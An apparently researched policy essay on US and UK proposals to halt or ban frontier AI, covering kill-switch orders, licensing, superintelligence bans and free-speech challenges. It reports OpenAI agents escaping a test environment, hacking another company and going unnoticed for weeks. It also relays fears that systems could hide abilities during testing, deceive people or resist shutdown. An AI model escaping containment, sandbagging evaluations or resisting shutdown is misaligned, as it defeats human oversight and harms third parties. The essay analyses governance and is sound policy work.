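Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Both bills name an official and require the order to fit the danger to some extent. The objection is much stronger on when an order is justified, because a hostile official could interpret either bill's conditions too broadly.

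#### How the bills would have applied in the summer of 2026

In June the government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and get help with hacking. Nobody had reported an incident of the kind the Kill Switch Act covers, so that bill would not have supported an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to show a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would have been difficult if the bypass method exposed only minor flaws, as Anthropic maintained.

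Anthropic also argued that other models could do the same thing. Maldonado thinks the government should have to show that they can't before it restricts an American model, since a restriction would otherwise bring no security and push users towards models that no US authority can monitor. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes the opposite approach. It excludes risks from information that is already public, but still counts them if the only other source is another AI model. Maldonado's rule has a serious drawback, because one reckless release could then prevent the government from restricting any later model with the same ability. But her point that a restriction would bring no security is fair where a foreign open-weight model already offers that ability to everyone.

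The Kill Switch Act fits the events of July better. Lieu and Moran introduced it after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Even under this bill, OpenAI might have had a defence, because it excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing". Homeland Security could answer that the models had left the test when they broke into someone else's computers, and it would probably win.

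Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm. An order would have required a further finding that the model threatened catastrophic harm. The two bills therefore cover different dangers, and Congress could sensibly combine them.

#### Evidence, deadlines and appeal

An order under the FRONTIER Act would go through these stages:

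1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
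4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed or the developer has met the conditions in it, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

A developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to overturn a final order on the ordinary ground that it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic had no such right in June, because the export statute excludes this kind of challenge.

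Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the power itself was unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days. A Secretary could impose the same restrictions for the same period under the Act, then withdraw them without ever having to defend them to a judge. But the bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, so the Secretary could not do this repeatedly.

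A company under a Kill Switch Act order could go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. It would also have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The order would have no expiry date. The best design would combine the FRONTIER Act's time limits with the Kill Switch Act's early access to a court.

The FRONTIER Act's evidence rules also have a gap. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a department that published none could issue final orders without a technical assessment. The hearing would be the developer's main protection, and the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose would run it.

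#### Abuse of power and secrecy

The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee and could use the power to punish a company or force concessions on another issue. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that official and would not need their agreement. A board with fixed terms would be more independent but might act more slowly.

The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other attempt. This would rule out another use of the Defense Production Act or export law for that purpose, but an official could try to avoid the clause by citing a different danger. The June letter, for instance, relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence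 would obtain the models.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the exclusivity clause could also stop Homeland Security from using its own power in the most serious cases, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would be a clear improvement on the secrecy in June. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but not provisional ones. The Secretary would also have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after an order but sets no deadline for it and does not require publication.

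#### Users who depend on a model

A shutdown also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that MPs warned that the episode showed the risk of relying on allies for important technology.

Supporters of a stop power reply that a well-drafted order need not cut off every user. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access. The Kill Switch Act lists milder measures for the department to consider when it writes its rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version. It also requires a company to warn users about an order where practicable.

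These provisions would have helped in June, when the order's reliance on nationality forced Anthropic to withdraw both models completely. But neither bill would compensate customers or give them a right to a hearing. A hospital that wanted an exemption would have to persuade the developer or the department to arrange one.

#### Training and internal use

The FRONTIER Act is the stronger bill here because it would let the Secretary suspend a model's "development" and "internal use" as well as its release. However, it may not cover unfinished training runs. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company a tenth of the way through a run could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The sponsors probably meant to include unfinished models, since the bill counts a company that has only begun such a run as a frontier developer. They could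 remove the ambiguity by adding unfinished models to the definition.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and any later model that the developer trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could distill the named model into a new one, shut down the original, and still comply. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and helped to break it, which could include a cloud company.

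Orders under the Kill Switch Act mainly apply to systems already in operation. The listed measures are to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend accounts and shut it down, and none of them clearly covers training. The bill also applies only to companies that sell a covered system to others, so it would not cover a wealthy laboratory that had never sold a product. Homeland Security might argue that the bill extends to a seller's unreleased models, but the company would have reasonable grounds to disagree.

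#### Auditors instead of licences

Officials cannot use a stop power unless they learn of the danger in time. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

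Probably only a handful of companies are that large. The Secretary could issue an order to a smaller developer but would have to rely on that developer's reports, tips from the public or information from other parts of government. The bill also gives the Commerce Department no general power to demand documents, whereas the Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security issue subpoenas. The emergency power would take effect immediately, but the verifiers might not start work until more than a year later.

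Verifiers could become too close to the companies that hire them, a problem familiar from financial auditing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would need a Commerce Department licence and would have to prove its independence from the industry. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would help create a market for verification but remove one reason to do it carefully.

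A developer would have to tell the department how it planned to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but would not have to follow them. If the developer refused, the department could do little unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors of frontier models, but not the models themselves. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register before training or operating a frontier model. The registration form mostly covers ownership and contact details, and officials would have no grounds to refuse a company that completes it and pays the fee. Operating without registration would cost $10,000 a day, a small sum for companies of this size.

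True licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, while an emergency order puts it on the government. Whoever has the burden loses when the evidence is unclear, so the choice depends mainly on which mistake seems worse. If a model is wrongly delayed, its developer and customers lose time and money, but a dangerous model that the government fails to stop could kill people.

The argument for licensing is strongest for open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a risk report no later than it publishes a model's weights. Officials who first learned of the danger from that report would be too late. A compulsory waiting period between the report and the release would give them time to act and be much less burdensome than a full licensing system. Maldonado agrees that any evaluation requirement for open-weight models should apply before publication.

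### The Great American AI Act draft and state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from earlier in the summer that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its sponsors kept the parts on frontier models and made several of them stricter. For example, they cut the time developers have to report an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. They also added the emergency power but dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, even though employees may be the first to know that a company is hiding something.

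The two texts also differ on state law. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models in general. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This would probably displace most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

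A state law that simply banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model does not obviously fall within any of the three areas. California or New York might therefore be able to restore the prohibitions they removed from their own bills. A developer would argue that a state ban conflicted with the federal system, and might succeed, but the bill's text does not settle the question.

Under the Kill Switch Act, states could still add their own rules unless those rules conflicted with a federal order. The bill's only express override of state law exempts information submitted by companies from freedom of information requests.

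### Prospects after the midterm elections

In August, Congressman Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year" (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Neither bill appears to have advanced in the lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when outgoing members still vote. Sponsors sometimes attach a stalled bill to the annual defence bill in those weeks, but the sponsors of these two would more likely have to reintroduce them next year.

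Each bill has a lead sponsor from each party, which should help its chances in committee whichever party is in control. There is also public demand for action. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

The White House may be the larger obstacle. The June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the head of export controls doubts that more regulation would improve national security. The FRONTIER Act would give the administration a clearer power than it has now but would stop it from improvising, so a president who valued that freedom might prefer no statute.

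### The ten gaps in British law

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, about five weeks after opening its inquiry. The inquiry began with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The same day, the committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

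The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each. The American bills would fill some of the same gaps:

| Gap in the UK | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm | Yes | Partly, by defining incidents |
| Statutory access to models | Through verifiers, at the largest developers | Subpoenas and inspections |
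| Independent checks on safety claims | Yes, at larger developers | Only after an order |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Emergency orders and regular risk reports | Shutdown capability |
| Safety evidence before release | A report no later than release | No |
| Compulsory incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Yes | Yes, after an incident |
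| Safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | A report, but no waiting period | No |
| Liability and redress | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No |

The committee recommends much more than a power to stop dangerous models. It wants enforceable containment during training and internal use, safety evidence before release, stronger safeguards when a developer plans to publish weights, and a power to withdraw a model after release. It has also called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

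The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would complement a stop power. With a stop power alone, a developer could take any risk until an official intervened. A duty would apply from the start, and a regulator could act on a breach without first proving an emergency.

#### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants the government to protect AISI's access to talented staff and the voluntary cooperation on which its testing depends. That is a good reason to have a separate body enforce the duty, since companies might share less with AISI if it were also the enforcer. But the separate regulator would need either its own experts or a reliable flow of information from AISI, and there may not be enough qualified people for two organisations.

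The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

#### Principles or detailed rules

A new regulator would also have to decide how specific its requirements should be. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed that legislators start with broad principles for safe development and deployment, have a regulator closely supervise how each developer applies them, and add detailed rules as knowledge improves. They reasoned that the risks were poorly understood and that developers were best placed to improve safety methods, which were still new. Detailed rules would be easier to enforce but would go out of date and encourage companies to comply superficially.

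Ritchie proposes a similar plan for the UK, which would make the principles that companies accepted at Seoul in 2024 enforceable and require testing before release. He complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". His plan has a practical advantage because most frontier developers have already agreed to the principles and could hardly call them unreasonable.

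If a prohibition is based on principles, a company may not know in advance whether it is breaking it. Principles also require a skilled regulator, and one that relied on developers to understand the technology could easily come to share their view of what was safe. A stop order avoids the uncertainty for companies because it specifies exactly what a named company must stop doing. A British statute could therefore reasonably use broad principles for everyday duties and a precisely defined trigger for emergency orders.

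#### The government's response

The government has not yet replied formally to the committee. Ministers normally have two months, so a reply is due by about 18 January 2027. Andy Burnham's statement on AI, twelve days after the committee's report, included none of the new powers over training, release or withdrawal. Jonathan Reynolds has since ruled out a law to slow frontier AI.

Pressure from Parliament continued on 4 December, when the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects the internet (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026).

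## The view that superintelligence should be banned outright

Supporters of a ban think officials might not learn that an artificial superintelligence was dangerous in time to use their power to stop it. A system better than people at hacking, planning and deception might hide its abilities during tests, or escape while its developer was still training it. A review before release or an emergency order would then come too late. They conclude that the law must forbid anyone from creating such a system.

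The argument for a ban depends on a strong premise, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel states in PoliticsHome: if a developer builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". A peer made a similar claim in a House of Lords debate in January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The premise is untested because no such system exists.

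Supporters' best evidence is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. More than 1,000 agents were involved, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. During that time, an official with the power to order a shutdown would have had no reason to use it. However, the incident is better evidence of poor monitoring than of a system that people cannot control once they notice what it is doing.

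### Who supports a ban

In the United States, the main sponsors are Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Some employees of AI companies back their bill, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe".

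The British campaign centres on ControlAI, a non-profit that drafted Sobel's bill. The Lords heard in January that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties support its campaign.

Some supporters want a ban with a condition for ending it. In 2025 the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other public figures signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus on the matter, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. The bill in Congress has no such condition and would make the ban permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it.

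### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, according to The Next Web's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The Senate version is S. 5493.

#### What the bill would ban

In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give two definitions of artificial superintelligence. A system would fall under the ban if it met either one:

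1. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
2. It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The Next Web, describing the text of the bill, reports a stricter version of the first definition, under which a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks. This matters because a system could match people at many tasks while beating them at few. The second definition fits the supporters' argument better, since they fear a loss of control, and a very clever system might be easy to control.

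The bill would also ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six (Schlangen, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Three others are a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The sixth is probably resistance to shutdown commands, which the sponsors mentioned when they announced the bill.

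Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits. The ban on deployment would cover use inside the developer's own company, which few existing powers cover. The ban on possession could make anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model a criminal, and the ban on funding would cover investors. Supporters want the ban to apply this early because they think a developer who waits for clear signs of superintelligence may have waited too long. Schlangen objects that models already in use have these traits, so a ban meant for future systems would also prohibit current ones.

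#### The pause and the new department

The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to The Next Web, means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That number matches the European Union's main threshold. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

The pause has no fixed end date, and the new department could take years to reach the point that would end it. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but Congress formed it mainly by merging existing agencies. A president who disliked the new department would prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

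After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill therefore combines a flat ban on superintelligence with a licensing system for advanced AI below that level. An advisory board of independent experts would give the department scientific and technical advice.

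The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destruction would be possible only while all the copies were on servers officials could find, so it would no longer be an option once someone had published the weights or the system had copied itself elsewhere, which is what supporters of the ban worry about most.

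#### Penalties

A company that broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored clear warnings could be guilty without meaning to build a banned system.

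These penalties are far heavier than the fines in California's SB 53. A rich developer could treat those fines as a business cost, but it could hardly do the same with dissolution.

The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse in January with the other unfinished bills unless Congress passes it first.

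### The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Supporters of a ban fear it could increase AI capabilities faster than officials or testers could respond.

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. The day before, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against RSI "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought that some Republicans might support it. That hope has some basis, since Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President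 Trump, already oppose data centres together, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. But Schlangen found that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need to define the term, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments. The law would have to specify how much of the research a person must still direct.

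Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has a similar plan. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and as one part of a wider bill on the AI industry. A temporary ban is easier for legislators to support because they don't have to decide whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

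### Alex Sobel's bill in the UK

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's draft has "Security" in its title.

An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill in this way, and Parliament does not appear to have published an official text. ControlAI published a full draft the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under its long title, which limits what a bill may cover, the draft would "prohibit the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" and establish "monitoring and control powers".

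#### What the draft would ban

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power over the state, without mentioning human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is close to the second definition in the American bill. The UK bill would therefore allow a system that outperformed every scientist but could not resist the authorities.

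The draft would make it a crime to work on such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of creating one, and a crime to intentionally deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a further fine for each day the offence continued.

The court would also have to order the forfeiture and destruction of anything relevant that the offender had used or produced, unless investigators needed it. The list includes model weights and computing infrastructure, so a judge might have to order a data centre destroyed.

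The draft deals with three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, at first | Designated suppliers keep a register of customers and report to the minister | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving these skills | Fine, or up to life for deliberate improvement |
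| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out with "material autonomy" | Nobody may do it intentionally | Up to life |

The draft's rule on skills treats work designed to improve one of them as work on superintelligence itself, and good intentions are no defence. A British security firm that trained a model to find and break into its clients' weak systems without supervision could therefore commit the draft's most serious offence.

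The rule on accelerants has the kind of definition Casar's proposal needs. Under the rule, an AI system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Engineers could still use AI to write code. A laboratory could probably comply by having someone approve every stage, although that person might start approving whatever the system proposed.

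The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could delegate enforcement to another public body. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) set out Sobel's earlier plan, in which AISI would be the regulator. The draft also lets the Home Secretary suspend work or issue emergency directions of up to six months at a time. It provides no special appeal, so a company would have to challenge an order in the High Court.

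#### Work outside the UK

The draft applies only to activities in the UK, so it would not cover most frontier training. But an activity counts as being in the UK if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. A team in London that trained a model on American servers might therefore commit an offence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the draft could matter much more than the small number of British data centres suggests.

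The draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban, verified by inspections, and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting every six months. Sobel presents the law as a first step towards a worldwide agreement. This partly answers ministers who say a British law would be futile, because its value would not depend only on what it stopped in Britain, but the law could still fail to persuade any other country.

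#### The second reading

The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. MPs do not appear to have debated it that day, and it has not become law.

Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commons normally reserves 13 Fridays in a session for them. Bills from MPs who won a place in an annual ballot usually go ahead of those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. If the House has not reached a bill by 2.30 p.m., a single MP can stop it by calling "object", and government whips often do. Ministers could give Sobel's bill government time, but they oppose the bill.

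#### The letter to the prime minister

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Labour's John McDonnell, the Conservative Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also signed.

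The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Burnham's later "Manchester Compact" seeks international rules on AI through the G20 but does not include a ban on superintelligence.

### ControlAI's licensing design

ControlAI has also designed a permanent regulator for models that fall short of superintelligence. Its draft bill contains no licences, so this design is a separate proposal. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into a statutory regulator that issued three kinds of licence:

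| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A detailed plan for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Automatic approval unless they significantly increase its capabilities |

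The compute threshold is low. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ operations a second would need about three years to reach 10²⁵, and roughly a hundred of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers used in 2023 could provide that speed. The low threshold would make it harder for developers to avoid the rules by splitting a training run between small sites, but it would also cover many universities and businesses that could never train a frontier model alone.

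The regulator would enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds:

- **Superintelligence:** No system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **Unbounded systems:** Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust case that its dangerous capabilities are under control.
- **Breakout:** No system may escape its environment. The regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that the developer had authorised.
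- **AI that improves AI:** No system should improve or develop other AI systems.

The last prohibition has no exception for work that people direct, so it could ban a model that helped an engineer fix another model's code. The autonomy requirement in ControlAI's later draft bill is a clear improvement. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application.

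### Objections and replies

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, called the American bill "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science and lower costs for families. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was also excited about the medical possibilities.

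His reply works for specialised tools, such as a small model that reads X-rays. It is less convincing for general models, because a model that is very good at biological research will probably also be good at AI research, which is one of the banned traits. Supporters of a ban would have to accept some lost or delayed cures to avoid a much larger loss. How much they would give up depends partly on how long the pause lasted, which the bill does not specify.

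Castro also fears a loss of competitiveness, and President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning against China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He argued that no other industry sets its own level of acceptable risk. That is a fair criticism of voluntary commitments, but it does not address what the United States should do if China does not pause.

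Sobel argues more convincingly that a superintelligence would be a danger to everyone, including the country that built it, rather than a weapon that country could use against its rivals. If he is right, a government gains nothing by winning the race. But a ban in one country would not protect its citizens from a system built in another, so his argument supports an international agreement more strongly than a national law. Sanders and Casar accept that an agreement is necessary, and their bill would make it US policy to seek one and to use export controls in the meantime.

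Sobel's reply also does not address systems just short of superintelligence. A very capable model that people could still control might give a country a military advantage, and the American bill would forbid many such models because of their precursor traits. A government that did not trust its rivals to stop at the same point would have a reason to reject a ban, even if it agreed with Sobel about superintelligence.

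Some people who share the supporters' fears prefer a different policy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill. He wants "a more measured approach" and has called for a deal with China that both sides can verify and enforce.

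## Whether a prohibition would survive in court

Congress could probably forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model, and Parliament certainly could. In both countries, courts would be most likely to overturn an order that officials issued under an old statute written for another purpose. American judges can also strike down a new Act of Congress that violates the Constitution, so drafting mistakes would have more serious consequences there than in the UK.

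### Free speech in the United States

A developer would argue that a model is made of code, that the First Amendment protects code as speech, and that the government therefore cannot stop anyone from publishing the model. The strength of this argument depends on which part of the model the law restricts.

#### Code

The First Amendment argument comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines read. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing,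 so *Bernstein* is not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be expressive, but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

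Most later cases have had the same outcome. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, cites rulings that upheld restrictions on nuclear reactor simulation software and on code for making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether software is speech, but each thought the government had a good enough reason to regulate it.

#### Weights and outputs

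No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher think they probably are not, because nobody can read trillions of parameters the way engineers read and discuss training algorithms. The parameters instruct a machine, much as object code does.

The First Amendment protects a song even when it is stored in a music file that nobody can read, so a developer could argue that being unreadable doesn't disqualify model weights from protection. The best answer is that a music file contains a particular work that somebody chose to record, while weights contain no particular message until a user asks for one.

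Outputs have a better claim to protection. A person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive speech. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

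#### The level of scrutiny

Even if a model is speech, the government can restrict it for a sufficient reason. A law that applies regardless of the speech's content faces intermediate scrutiny and must be substantially related to an important government interest. A law that targets particular content faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass.

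The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, where about 170 million people used it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, because Congress could justify the law by the danger of Chinese data collection without relying on the content of the videos. An American developer would point out that the decision depended on foreign control.

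Developers would also argue that a safety test is content-based. If officials block a model because it produces instructions for making a pathogen, they are objecting to the content of its output. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would agree and apply strict scrutiny.

The government might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the case is a good analogy for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. Since they wrote, the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 has given the government a concrete example.

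A law would be more likely to survive in court if it restricted what a model does rather than what it explains. Breaking into a hospital's computers is conduct, even though the model does it by producing text.

#### Licensing as a prior restraint

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

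Courts treat licensing more leniently if it has safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the licensing body must decide quickly, the applicant must have prompt access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. Later cases also require clear standards. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme for models would probably be lawful if it had these safeguards.

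The *Freedman* safeguards would move the burden of proof from the developer to the government, removing one of the main attractions of licensing. Congress could avoid this only if judges regarded the scheme as content-neutral, like the permits for using a public park in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where the Supreme Court did not require the safeguards.

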